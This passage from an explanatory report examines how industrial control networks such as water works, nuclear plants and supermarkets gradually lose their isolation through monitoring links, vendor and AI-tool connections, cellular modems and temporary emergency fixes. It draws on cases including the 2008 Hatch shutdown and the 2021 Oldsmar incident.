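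Even security staff need plant data. In guidance for energy companies, NIST recommends combining near-real-time data from control, office and door-access systems so that staff can recognise abnormal conditions. At the water works, an analyst might see that somebody reprogrammed a PLC at a pumping station when no one had unlocked the door. Detecting this requires another flow of data out of the control network.

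### What owners gained

Henderson credits standard computing with more sophisticated control schemes, more productive engineers and better business decisions. Carhart adds that owners can monitor parts for signs of failure and plan replacements months ahead. These benefits are real, but neither source compares a plant's costs before and after it connected, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

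Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant, estimated that an unplanned nuclear shutdown forces a utility to buy replacement power at about $1 million a day (Krebs, 2008, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*). If plant data helped engineers catch one failing pump and avoid a two-day shutdown, it would save roughly $2 million, enough to buy many servers. A water works would lose much less money if its revenue stopped for a day.

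Electricity grids have the strongest case for connection. Carhart explains that a wind or solar farm consists of many scattered generating devices that somebody must monitor and coordinate. Homes with solar panels need smart meters to record the electricity they use and sell back. Renewable sources also provide less inertia, the steadying effect that heavy spinning generators have on a grid's frequency when supply or demand suddenly changes. Operators therefore need detailed measurements and adjustments at machine speed, and an isolated wind farm would be of little use to them. These needs justify linking generating sites to a control centre but don't require a link to the company's office, although the people who sell the power will soon ask for one.

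### Why data flowing out needs traffic flowing back

On an ordinary network, a connection used only to view plant data almost always carries messages in both directions, though a manager may reasonably think of it as one-way. Most plant data travels over TCP, the protocol that also carries web pages, which requires both ends to send messages. To update its copy in the DMZ, the historian sends a request to open a connection, the copy answers, and the historian confirms. The historian then sends its readings, and the copy acknowledges them so that any missing data can be resent.

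A firewall that lets the readings out must therefore let replies in, even if its rules allow only the control side to open a connection. If the historian software that receives those replies has a flaw, an attacker who controls the copy may be able to exploit it with a malformed reply. Only hardware such as a one-way gateway removes the return path.

If an office program queries the control-side historian directly, the connection starts in the office, so the firewall has to admit log-ins and queries from there. OPC can carry new values into a control system as well as readings out of it. An account set up for reading may also have permission to write, and nobody could tell from the manager's charts.

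OPC's older form made it hard for Henderson's team to write a narrow firewall rule. Firewall rules usually refer to ports, numbers that direct traffic to the right program on a computer. OPC used a new random port for each connection, so a simple rule would have needed to open all the high-numbered ports, including many that malicious programs used. The team found published instructions for restricting Windows to a small range of ports and then wrote a narrow rule. An engineer who didn't know about this setting could have opened every port instead. The data would have arrived just as reliably, and the manager would have seen no difference on the screen.

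### What one dashboard leaves behind

Suppose the manager of the water works asks for a live dashboard of pumping rates and chlorine levels on her office computer. The DMZ already holds a copy of plant data for billing, but the historian updates it only at night. A contractor builds the dashboard properly, with no direct link from the office to the control network. Two years later the manager moves to another job, and her successor prefers a weekly report.

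| Added for the dashboard | Purpose | Two years later, after its cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Server in the DMZ | Holds a live copy of the historian's data | Still running |
| Web server on the business network | Draws the charts | Removed by the IT department |
| Account on the OPC server | Lets the historian collect extra tags | Still active |
| Account on the live copy, for the historian | Writes new readings | Still active |
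| Account on the live copy, for the web server | Reads the data | Still active, with its password in an old backup |
| Contractor's administrator account | Sets up and repairs the live copy | Still active |
| Staff log-ins to the dashboard | View the charts | Gone with the web server |
| Firewall rule: historian to live copy | Carries the readings | Still open and in use |
| Firewall rule: web server to live copy | Carries the queries | Still open |
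| Firewall rule: jump server to live copy | Allows remote administration | Still open |
| Firewall rule: live copy to office time server | Keeps the clocks in step | Still open |

The IT department removed the web server because it appeared on a list of machines with software licences to renew. The other items belong to the control engineers, the contractor or the firewall administrator, and cancelling a dashboard doesn't automatically create a task for any of them. Meanwhile, a maintenance planner has found the live copy and got a fifth firewall rule so her spreadsheet can read pump hours from it. Anyone who proposes to switch off the copy now has to find her another source.

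The leftover query rule's effect can also change without anyone editing the rule. Firewall rules commonly identify a machine by its network address. If the IT department later gives the web server's old address to a computer in the training room, that computer can reach the live copy. A person using it would still need a password, and the firewall would still stop the live copy from opening a connection to the control network. If the contractor had bypassed the DMZ and linked the dashboard directly to the control-side historian, the training-room computer would have gained a path into the control network.

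The water works is imaginary, but its leftover accounts are realistic. When Henderson's team reviewed the users of their control system, they quickly found many unused accounts from its commissioning. The accounts had remained even though the system was, by his description, well documented, with data flows that were easy to trace.

### The Hatch shutdown of March 2008

On March 7, 2008, a computer set up to monitor plant data caused Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant near Baxley, Georgia, to shut down. The reactor was running at full power while an engineer from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology operations, was changing the software on a server that collected chemistry data. According to Krebs, this computer was on the plant's business network and monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems.

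According to Boyes and Weiss, the same vendor's software was running on a control PC for the condensate demineralizers, which purify the water that forms when the plant's steam condenses. The software automatically synchronised tags between connected computers. The engineer's change set values on the chemistry server to zero, and the software copied the zeros to the control PC, which sent them to the PLC. The PLC switched to manual control with a demand for zero flow and closed all seven of the demineralizers' outlet valves.

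The operators reported the event to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that afternoon. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), the unit lost the flow of water that feeds the reactor, and the level in the vessel began to drop. At 2:46 p.m., with the water three inches above the instrument's zero mark, the reactor shut down automatically. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below the mark, leaving roughly 90 inches of water above the fuel. Emergency pumps had started at 35 inches below the mark and brought the level back up. The flow from one pumping system fluctuated until operators took manual control, and all other systems worked as designed.

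The unit stayed offline for 48 hours, which at Weiss's rate would have cost about $2 million in replacement power. Southern Company spokeswoman Carrie Phillips told Krebs that the emergency systems had performed as designed and that the malfunction never endangered the plant's safety.

Phillips also said that company technicians knew certain computers on Hatch's business and control networks had full two-way communication. But the engineer who installed the update did not know that the software synchronised data between them, or that restarting the office computer would force a reset on the control side. The engineer had apparently assumed that a computer for monitoring the plant could not change anything in it, which was natural because the computer's whole purpose was to collect data. According to slides on the NRC website, even restarting a plant's control system can be dangerous, whereas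 restarting an office email server injures nobody.

The technicians had discovered the two-way link during a review of cyber vulnerabilities but had not yet corrected it. Their discovery suggests the network had been less isolated than its owners believed. Neither account gives the date when the link became two-way. Because the vendor's software synchronised data automatically, the link may have been two-way since installation.

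Krebs wrote that the safety systems mistook missing data for a drop in cooling water, but the notice to the NRC records a real drop, so the safety systems responded correctly. Krebs attributes the reset to the computer's restart, while Boyes and Weiss attribute it to the changed values. Both could be right if the new values took effect when the computer restarted. The notice lists the cause as still under investigation, so the explanation comes from Krebs, who cites a report to the regulator, and from Boyes and Weiss. Weiss was also one of Krebs's sources, so the two articles are not fully independent, but the company's spokeswoman confirmed the central facts.

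Computerworld's *When system updates can kill* says the Hatch control systems may have been properly separated from the outside world, in which case an internet scan would have missed the link. The case also weakens the exception Byres made for nuclear reactor controls. The valves at Hatch belonged to a water-purification system, which an engineer might not count as reactor control, but closing them shut down the reactor.

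Southern Company's engineers afterwards physically removed every network connection between the affected servers. This prevented a repeat of the accident but also ended the automatic data feed. If the chemistry staff still needed those readings in the office, somebody had to carry them there or build another link.

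## Why do remote monitoring, cloud analytics and AI tools add connections?

Remote monitoring, cloud analytics and many AI tools send plant data beyond the business network to computers that another company runs, and often that company also sends something back. After Southern Company's engineers removed the cables at Hatch, somebody could still have carried the chemistry readings to the office. Carrying them by hand isn't an option if the person who needs them works for a pump manufacturer in another country, or if the site has no staff.

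### What owners are buying

Many owners want early warning of breakdowns. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other agencies, describes a fictional company that wants an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Those targets aren't evidence of what real buyers achieve, but the example is realistic about what such a system needs: the generator's past sensor readings, its maintenance records, and the ability to process large amounts of new data in near real time.

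A plant could run this analysis on a computer in its control room, but suppliers have a good reason to run it in their own data centres. A company that collects readings from 2,000 similar pumps can recognise a fault that the water works has never had. OT operators were already using more outside computing before the current interest in AI. In SANS Institute's *SANS 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (2024), 26% of respondents used cloud technologies for control-system applications, significantly more than in earlier years.

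Connections also save wages. Keeping one operator on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is about five people's work after allowing for holidays and illness. A company with six water works would need about 30 operators to keep one on duty at each, but only about ten if it ran all six from one control room with two on duty. Carhart gives a larger example, in which a single control centre adjusts power transmission across a mountain range and several substations. This kind of link carries commands from its first day because the centre has to control distant equipment.

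Some owners can't find enough staff. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that a third of respondents were deploying AI or automation tools to cope with possible staff shortages.

The wind and solar farms that Carhart describes are different because their owners never planned to put an operator beside each turbine, so the link didn't replace anyone. Such a site, if built with a documented link to a control centre, hasn't lost any isolation, though decay can begin later if people use the link for unapproved purposes.

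### From a pump bearing to the supplier's data centre

Suppose the water works pays the maker of its six main pumps to watch for worn bearings. A damaged bearing knocks many times in each turn of the shaft, and the shaft may turn 25 times a second. The historian stores one reading a second, so it can't record the knocking. The maker therefore bolts two vibration sensors to each pump and wires them to a small computer in the pump hall, called the collection unit.

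If each of the 12 sensors takes 25,600 measurements a second at two bytes each, they produce about 53 gigabytes a day. Sending all of it would be expensive, so the unit calculates how strong the vibration is at each frequency and sends a summary every few minutes. It also reads speed, flow and pressure from the PLC to determine how hard each pump is working, because a vibration that is normal at full speed may indicate a fault at half speed. As a result, a service that began with sensors on the outside of a pump now has a connection to the pump's controller.

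The data then crosses several boundaries:

| Where the data crosses | What passes | Who runs the receiving end |
|---|---|---|
| PLC to collection unit | Pump speed, flow and pressure | The supplier, which writes the unit's software |
| Control network to DMZ | Those readings and the vibration summaries | The water works |
| DMZ to internet | The same data, encrypted | The works' internet provider |
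| Internet to data centre | The same data, decrypted on arrival | The supplier and the cloud company that hosts its servers |
| Data centre to analysts | Charts and alerts | The supplier or a subcontractor |
| Data centre to business network | Warnings and repair advice | The works' maintenance planner |

The connection from the PLC to the collection unit is easy to overlook because no cable leaves the building. But the unit is on the control network and runs software that the works' own engineers probably can't inspect. Encryption stops strangers on the internet from reading the data, but also prevents the works' firewall from checking what the messages contain.

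Once the data reaches the internet, the owner's control over it depends mainly on the contract. CISA tells owners to find out how AI vendors access and use their data, especially from the cloud or from abroad. It also warns that an attacker could use a central store of operating data to plan a more precise attack on the equipment. Suppliers can hold a lot of this material. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* describes reports in August 2026 that attackers had leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies the water sector. The leak alone doesn't show that the attackers could enter any customer's plant, but some suppliers do have access. After the SolarWinds attack, Dragos found suppliers' maintenance links to turbine controls.

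Survey evidence suggests that incidents often begin with outside access. Channel Post MEA's *21.5% of Organizations Experienced an ICS/OT Cyber Incident in Past Year* reports that half of the incidents in a 2025 SANS survey, sponsored by the security vendor OPSWAT, started with unauthorised external access. Only about 70 of the survey's little over 330 respondents (21.5%) had experienced an incident, so the estimate of one half is rough.

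### What "outbound only" means

Suppliers often reassure owners that a monitoring link is "outbound only". They usually mean that the firewall allows the collection unit to open a connection to the data centre but blocks connections opened from outside. This usefully hides the unit from anyone scanning the internet for vulnerable controllers, because the firewall doesn't respond to the scan. During the 2026 attacks on water systems, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) similarly told owners to "remove inbound port exposure", a phrase from joint guidance on secure connectivity.

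However, "outbound" describes only which side opens the connection. Replies still come back, as they do on the historian's link to the DMZ. The replies to the historian were mostly acknowledgements, but a monitoring service may be designed to send instructions over the return path.

At the water works, this could happen as follows. The collection unit opens an encrypted session to the supplier's server and authenticates itself. The firewall records the session and admits any traffic that comes back through it. The unit then requests any messages addressed to it and keeps the session open. Two days later, an analyst at the data centre notices something odd about pump 4 and leaves an instruction on the server for the unit to measure that pump more often. The server sends the instruction through the open session, and the unit changes its settings. The firewall's log shows only one connection,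 which the unit opened from inside.

The supplier can send new software to the unit in the same way. It can also set up a tunnel, which carries one connection inside another. If the unit can reach the PLC, an engineer at the supplier's office could then run PLC programming software as if she were in the pump hall. An attacker who had taken over the supplier's server could use the same functions, even if the works had closed every inbound port.

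The facility manager can test the supplier's claim by asking whether the supplier ever updates the unit without sending someone to the site. If it does, the link carries instructions into the facility.

CISA's guidance on AI recommends a stricter arrangement, in which the plant pushes data out for AI systems to use and those systems have no persistent access to the OT network. The water works could do this by copying its readings to a server in the DMZ and letting the supplier collect them there. The supplier would then have no session with any machine on the control network, though an attacker who took over the DMZ server could still try to exploit its link to the historian. A one-way gateway would remove that return path, but the supplier could then no longer adjust or repair the collection unit remotely. Somebody would have to visit whenever the unit needed new software, which gives both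 sides a reason to prefer the ordinary link.

### How a reading service comes to adjust settings

A monitoring contract can grow a long way without anyone editing the firewall rule. The pump contract might develop like this:

| Year | What the supplier does | What changes at the works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads vibration, speed, flow and pressure | A contractor installs the unit and the firewall administrator adds a rule |
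| 2 | Updates the unit and changes its sampling rate from the data centre | Nothing |
| 3 | Emails a recommended speed for each pump every morning | An operator types in the speeds |
| 4 | Sends the speeds to the unit, which writes them to the PLC when an operator accepts them | The unit gains permission to write, if it didn't already have it |
| 5 | Sends the speeds at night without waiting for an operator | The supplier changes a setting in its own software |

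Each step makes sense to the people who take it. By the third year, the supplier has enough data to see that two pumps at moderate speed use less electricity than one at full speed. The operator who types in the recommendations every morning has never had reason to reject one, and occasionally makes a typing mistake. Letting the unit enter the numbers saves time and may well be more accurate.

The collection unit may also have write access without anyone having decided to grant it. Modbus, an old and widely used industrial protocol, has no built-in way to check who is sending a command. Unless engineers have restricted the PLC by some other means, a unit that can read a pump's speed setting over Modbus can usually change it too. In that case, the collection unit has been able to control the pumps since the first year, and only the supplier's software has limited it to reading data.

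If the owners did not knowingly approve the change in the fourth year, the plant's isolation has decayed, even though the network drawing and the firewall rules are the same. An auditor who checked both against the original approval would find nothing wrong. To detect the change, she would have to read the supplier's current contract and find out what the unit can write.

The pump contract is a hypothetical example, and the evidence that real contracts expand in this order is indirect. Carhart describes a general shift from people watching distant equipment to computers raising and lowering production faster than human operators could. CISA expects more "intelligent devices" whose AI can modify control. Neither source follows individual contracts over time, so they don't show how often a service bought for monitoring ends up changing settings.

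### How a cellular modem bypasses the boundary

The pump service passes through the works' own firewall, but a cellular modem bypasses it. Suppose a contractor looks after a pumping station five miles from the works. To avoid driving there whenever an alarm sounds, he plugs the station's PLC into a modem with a SIM card, and the modem joins the mobile network like a phone. He can now check the PLC from home. The data travels from the PLC to the mobile carrier and then to the internet, without passing through the firewall, the DMZ or the jump server.

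The SIM contract and the modem's settings determine whether strangers can also reach the PLC. If the carrier gives the modem a public internet address and the contractor sets the modem to forward incoming connections, anyone who finds the address can try to log in to the PLC. Many older PLCs have no password or still use the default one. Carriers can instead put a company's SIM cards on a private network that the public can't reach. This is much safer, although the traffic still bypasses the works' firewall.

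The water company may never find the modem, because its security staff probably scan the company's own internet addresses and the modem's address belongs to the mobile carrier. The contractor may also be paying the bill. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* quotes a CISA alert of July 30, 2026, which warned even organisations with mature security that their routine scans and records may not include modems installed by operators, vendors or system integrators.

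Attackers hit more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems that month, and SC Media reports that they typically targeted PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many had no firewall or gateway between them and the internet. The FBI and the EPA said such modems were for remote field connectivity and access, meaning that people had installed them to reach equipment without travelling to it.

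Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reported in late November that hundreds of water controllers were open to the internet, and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising. If so, these controllers are among the clearest examples of isolation decay. This is uncertain because an internet scan can show that a controller uses a mobile network, but not who fitted the modem or what the utility knew.

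Refrigeration has similar needs. A supermarket chain or its refrigeration contractor would want an alarm before the food spoils, and might also want to restart a compressor or begin a defrost without sending a technician. These are likely but unconfirmed reasons for the connections in hundreds of French supermarkets where, according to Nozomi Networks' *French Supermarket Fridge Cyberattacks and the Risks of Internet-Connected OT*, attackers hijacked exposed refrigeration controllers. Carhart, writing after these attacks, quotes an IT specialist who could see no reason to connect a refrigerator except to watch its temperature remotely, and who thought an unconnected thermometer would do that job. But nobody is in the shop to read a thermometer in the middle of the night. The attackers' control of the equipment also suggests that the connections allowed more than temperature readings.

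### Why removing a link costs more than adding it

The company that runs six water works from one control room needs 20 fewer operators than it would if it staffed each site. The links might have cost a few thousand dollars per site to install. If an operator costs $80,000 a year, going back to staffed sites would cost $1.6 million a year, and the company would first have to find and train 20 people. These figures are invented, but even if they were quite different, removing the links would still cost far more than installing them did.

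Maintenance comes to depend on the link too. Before it used the pump monitoring service, the works replaced every bearing on a fixed schedule and kept two spare pumps. The service gives early warning of faults, so the works now replaces bearings only when the supplier advises, and it has sold one of the spares. Cancelling would mean restoring the old schedule and buying another pump. The supplier's guarantee on the pumps may also depend on receiving the data.

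CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A SANS survey of 696 practitioners, reported in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure* (2026), gives some idea of how dependent plants have become on automation in general. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know. If their main automation vendor disappeared, 58% would be down within a year, and only 10% could operate indefinitely.

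These figures suggest that many plants would struggle to return to older ways of working, which removing a link can require. They are less direct evidence of dependence on outside connections, because a plant can rely completely on an isolated central control system, and it can need a vendor for spare parts without giving the vendor remote access.

The people who decide on security budgets may underestimate how much their plants depend on the link to the office network. Every security chief who answered the SANS survey expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over that network. 38% expected to run indefinitely with the control systems cut off, and 62% expected to manage temporarily by hand. SANS cautions that it surveyed fewer leaders than practitioners. Still, a security chief who believes the plant can disconnect whenever it needs to has less reason to worry about that dependence.

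Government advice during the water attacks also assumed that remote access would continue. MeriTalk reports that CISA urged utilities to take PLCs off the public internet immediately, but to route remote access through an encrypted link or a secure gateway, a guarded entry point similar to a jump server. CISA also pointed the sector to guidance on secure remote access. This was probably the right advice for a small utility that can't afford to staff every pumping station. It makes the remote connections safer but doesn't reduce the utility's dependence on them.

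### AI tools connected to control systems

AI tools are the newest reason to connect a plant. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that, in a separate SANS survey in 2026, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the tools already in operation, 26% had write access, so they could send data or commands into a control system, usually through the cloud. Respondents didn't know whether a further 26% could do this.

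The figure for write access covers only organisations with AI in operation. Even if every organisation in the 37% had a working system, those with confirmed write access would make up about 10% of the whole survey. Help Net Security gives no sample size for this survey, and the 696 practitioners were in the other SANS survey. SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) thanks a sponsor and lists its author, Michael Hoffman, and OPSWAT's director of product marketing as speakers at a presentation of the results on October 6, 2026. OPSWAT sells industrial security products, so it benefits if owners worry about these connections. The percentages are best read as a rough indication of how common write access is.

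The 26% who were unsure are especially relevant to isolation decay, because an owner who doesn't know what a network allows can't compare it with its intended state. One explanation, from Hoffman's report, is that a typical system involves an AI platform, a cloud host and the automation vendor whose equipment it reaches, and none of them documents whether the combination can send commands. At the water works, the AI company might correctly state that its product only recommends a chlorine dose, and the cloud host that it only passes messages. The automation vendor might explain in its manual that its equipment accepts new setpoints from any approved program. The manager could read all three documents and still not realise that a recommendation can reach the dosing pump without anyone looking at it.

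Hoffman recommends placing checks between the AI and the controller to reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap the speed of any change, flag unusual values and require a person to approve changes that affect safety. If the works normally keeps chlorine between 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre, these checks would stop a request for 5. They might not stop a request for 0.5, which is within the limits but could leave too little chlorine in the water at the far end of a long pipe. An operator might catch that mistake if the works classes every dosing change as a safety matter.

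Few owners seem to have worked out which decisions need this treatment. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) describes a survey of industrial organisations about AI in OT security, which Takepoint Research ran for two vendors. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Most of the AI use the survey found was in monitoring. A third of respondents used AI to detect threats and raise alerts, and 5% had agentic AI, which can take actions on its own, in production. A tool that only raises alerts can work from a copy of the network's traffic, while one that blocks a suspicious connection needs some control over the network.

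AI tools also need maintenance for as long as they are in use. CISA explains that a model may become less accurate when the process changes. If the water works adds filters that alter the normal flow, a model trained on the old flow may start to raise false alarms. The supplier will then need recent readings to retrain it, and the works will have to install the corrected model. Running the model on a computer inside the plant avoids a permanent link to the cloud, but the works still has to bring in updates, which Byres would expect somebody to carry in on a USB drive.

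CISA and its partners advise owners who use AI to keep a person involved wherever it actively controls equipment, ensure the process can fall back to ordinary automation or manual control, and send any new remote connection through the existing DMZ or jump server. They also say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. The agencies suggest that buyers ask vendors whether a product can work on site without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud, and that they secure the right to switch AI features off. At the water works, someone would have to ask before ordering a replacement for a worn-out PLC. But the person placing the order may be a maintenance buyer who is comparing prices and delivery dates and has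 no reason to think that a like-for-like replacement could change the network.

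## How do temporary fixes become permanent connections?

Engineers sometimes open a connection in an emergency to fix a fault. They expect to need it for a few hours, so nobody adds it to the network drawing or plans its removal.

### A pump failure at the water works

At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, the power at the water works dips for a second. The PLC that runs the six main pumps restarts, but none of the pumps will start. The town's storage tanks hold about six hours of water. If they run dry, pressure in the pipes will fall, dirty groundwater may leak in, and the company will have to tell the whole town to boil its water.

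The engineer on call can't find the fault, and the specialist who wrote the pump program lives five hours' drive away. She could log in through the jump server in the DMZ if she had an account there, but the administrator who creates accounts is away until Monday. As an unofficial workaround, the engineer adds a firewall rule that lets the engineering workstation reach the internet, then installs desktop-sharing software on it.

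This kind of software shows one computer's screen on another and lets a distant user move the mouse and type. The copy on the workstation connects to the software company's server and displays an ID number and a password. The engineer reads them out over the phone, the specialist types them into her copy, and the server joins the two connections. Both computers connect outwards, so the engineer doesn't have to open an inbound port. By 2:45 the specialist has found that the power dip wiped a setting. She restores it, and the pumps start.

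The engineer made a good decision. If the specialist had driven to the works, she would have arrived with less than an hour of water left in the tanks.

The specialist asks him to leave the software running so she can check on Monday that the setting has held. He sets it to start with the computer and gives it a fixed password so that nobody has to sit at the workstation and read out a new one. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, an advisory about an incident in Florida, recommends that owners start remote-access software manually and require someone at the computer to approve any access beyond viewing. With those settings, the specialist could not have reconnected without help from someone at the works.

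On Monday she finds the setting correct. In March a pump trips, and she fixes it from home in ten minutes. By the summer, operators phone her whenever a pump misbehaves, and the maintenance manager has stopped paying for her quarterly visits. The firewall rule is still labelled "temporary", but the works now relies on the link to maintain its pumps.

If the engineer had plugged a mobile-data dongle into the workstation instead, there would be no firewall rule for anyone to find. Benjamin Bachmann, who directs information security at the industrial services company Bilfinger, says in Help Net Security's *The air gap is a myth and other OT security truths* that people typically believe in an air gap until they find a forgotten dongle in a cabinet.

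### Why closing a link is harder than opening it

| | Opening the link | Closing the link |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The engineer on call | Nobody in particular |
| Deadline | Before the tanks run dry | None |
| Visible result | The pumps start | None, if all goes well |
| Work needed | One firewall rule and one download | Finding out who uses the link, agreeing a time, testing afterwards |
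| What might go wrong | An attack, perhaps years later | Something stops working the same day |

The engineer takes a personal risk if he deletes the rule. A colleague may have started using it to download software updates since the night of the failure, and the rule doesn't record who depends on it. If deleting it breaks something, everyone will know he caused it. Leaving it in place is less risky for him, because if an attacker uses it in six years, he may have moved to another job.

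The engineer's interests can differ from the company's, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an attacker has a 1-in-500 chance each year of getting in through the link and doing $2 million of damage, an expected loss of $4,000 a year. Closing the link takes $400 of staff time and has a 5% chance of causing a $20,000 disruption, for a total expected cost of $1,400. Leaving aside the savings on the specialist's visits, the company recovers that cost in about four months. But the engineer would have to do the work and take the blame for any disruption, and he would get no credit for preventing an attack.

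There is some evidence that real organisations behave this way. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, cites a 2018 report in which the security firm Positive Technologies found that industrial organisations often leave known vulnerabilities unfixed because they fear any change might cause downtime. ProPublica also describes a New York state audit of Syracuse's water system, which found accounts that still worked long after the employees had stopped working for the city. Neither finding concerns emergency links, but a departed employee's account should be among the easiest things to close, since the person no longer needs it.

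An attack can make closing a remote connection urgent for a while. *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (Homeland Security News Wire) reports that in the July 2026 attacks on US water systems, hackers targeted at least 30 of Minnesota's municipal systems over two days. Utilities responded by shutting down control computers and sending staff to operate equipment by hand. Some utilities across the affected states also issued boil-water notices, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). Once the attack is over, though, small utilities have a strong reason to reconnect, because they use remote connections to receive alarms after hours and let vendors diagnose faults.

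Bachmann told Help Net Security that his company negotiates such decisions in advance to avoid arguing about them at 3 a.m. Its staff write down which zone to cut off, under what conditions and at what cost per hour, and then practise. He was discussing how to contain an attack, but a plant could use the same method to decide who may open an emergency link, who must close it and when it expires.

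### Remote access during the 2020 pandemic

Within a few months, the pandemic forced staff who normally worked on site at plants around the world to work from home. Kaspersky's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems* (2021) tracked the share of industrial computers that other machines could reach through Microsoft's remote desktop protocol (RDP), which lets a person use a Windows computer from a distance. The share rose continuously from January to April 2020. It then fluctuated, fell, and stabilised slightly above its level before the pandemic.

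If those figures are representative, owners removed most of the extra access within the year, which counts against the idea that temporary connections always become permanent. The remaining increase may include some connections that were no longer needed, but many people were still working from home at the end of 2020 and needed the access. The share in 2022 or 2023, after most of them had returned to the workplace, would be a better test.

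Kaspersky, a security software company, counted only Windows computers that ran its products and whose owners had agreed to share data. These computers included operator screens, historians and engineering workstations. The company couldn't tell how many of the RDP-accessible computers could be reached only from inside the plant and how many from the office or outside the organisation. The total could also have stayed stable while some plants closed their access and others opened it.

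SecurityWeek quotes Kaspersky as saying the increase could mean that IT and security staff had authorised most of the new RDP sessions. If so, the plants had knowingly accepted more access, and isolation decayed only where they kept that access after they no longer needed it. SecurityWeek also reports that industrial organisations' use of remote administration tools had been falling steadily until February 2020. If RDP access would also have fallen without the pandemic, the pandemic had a larger lasting effect than a comparison with January 2020 suggests.

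For most of 2020, when the share of industrial computers with RDP access rose or fell, the share on which Kaspersky blocked attempts to guess RDP passwords did the same about a month later. Kaspersky could only guess at the reason for the delay, but the pattern suggests that even a few weeks of access can attract attacks.

Dragos said its figure for clients' external connections more than doubled from 2020 to 2021, and the figure then fell between 2021 and 2023. This pattern could also fit a surge in connections during the pandemic followed by a clean-up. But Dragos's definitions changed too much from year to year for the figures to show whether the same plants opened links and later closed them.

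### The unused software at Oldsmar

In Oldsmar, a Florida city of about 15,000 people, remote-access software apparently stayed on a water plant's computer after staff had stopped using it. On February 5, 2021, an operator at the plant noticed someone connect remotely at about 8 a.m. According to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar’s Water Treatment Plant* (2021), this caused no concern because supervisors regularly logged in to monitor the system. At 1:30 p.m. the operator reported that a remote user was raising the level of sodium hydroxide, or lye, which the plant adds in small amounts to make the water less acidic. The operator immediately reversed the change.

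The setting had risen from 100 parts per million to 11,000, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*. ProPublica gives 1,100, but 11,000 matches other descriptions of a more than hundredfold increase.

Sheriff Bob Gualtieri said the intruder had used TeamViewer, a desktop-sharing program. In CNN reports carried by ABC 17 News and KVIA, he said the plant had moved to a Google Chrome product and hadn't used TeamViewer for about six months, but it was still on the system. The Massachusetts government's *Notice to Public Water Suppliers* says all the plant's computers shared one password for remote access and appeared to connect directly to the internet without a firewall.

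Oldsmar's staff seem to have used TeamViewer for routine work, so it probably didn't begin as an emergency fix. But they had little more reason to remove it than the engineer has to delete his firewall rule. The new tool gave supervisors a working log-in on the day they installed it, and uninstalling TeamViewer would not have changed their work.

Officials later questioned whether an attack had happened. Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, called it a "non-event" at a conference in 2023. According to the Tampa Bay Times (2023), he said FBI officials' prevailing theory was that the employee who reported the change had caused it by accident. He also said detectives had assumed a remote attack after learning that a consultant could log in to five computers through a virtual private network, which encrypts remote connections.

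The FBI was more cautious, saying it had not been able to confirm that a targeted cyber intrusion started the incident, though it did not rule one out. The sheriff's office told the newspaper that its investigation was still open. CISA's advisory now includes the FBI's statement, but its opening sentence still says that unidentified actors gained unauthorised access. The advisory describes TeamViewer only as a possible route.

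WaterISAC, the industry's threat-sharing centre, had suggested an innocent explanation early on, according to CyberScoop. Somebody with authorised access may have meant to enter a number such as 110 but failed to delete the two zeros from the old value of 100, which would produce 11,000. This is plausible, but it remains a guess.

The Oldsmar plant could have kept unused software whether or not anyone attacked it. The evidence that it did comes largely from the sheriff, and the FBI couldn't confirm his account of an attack, so this evidence is weaker than the number of news reports suggests. Still, ABC Action News quotes Braithwaite, who had good reason to defend the plant, admitting to "our many vulnerabilities". The case is fair evidence that a plant can keep a remote link it no longer uses, but it only weakly supports the claim that anyone exploited one.

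WaterISAC's *Even the Basics are Critical for Critical Infrastructure* (2021) advises utilities to turn remote access on only when they need it and off again after each session. This would also make an unexpected session easier to recognise. At Oldsmar, supervisors logged in so often that the operator had no reason to question an 8 a.m. connection.

Publicity about the reported attack also made other cities more willing to pay for cybersecurity, even though the incident may have been a typing error. According to the Tampa Bay Times, Braithwaite said local city managers thanked him for months because every request for cybersecurity money had become "an absolute yes".

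### How exceptions build up in a firewall

At a plant with a firewall, each emergency can leave another rule behind. Many firewalls read their rules from the top and apply the first one that matches, so an engineer in a hurry can put a broad rule at the top and be confident it will work. But the broad rule may also match traffic that narrower rules further down used to handle, and those rules then no longer have an effect. If somebody deletes the broad rule five years later, the old ones apply again, and some will refer to computers the plant has since replaced.

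An administrator can look for unneeded rules by counting how often each one matches traffic, but a rule with no matches in six months may still be needed for an annual report or the next pump failure. Keeping it is safer for the administrator, so the list of rules grows.

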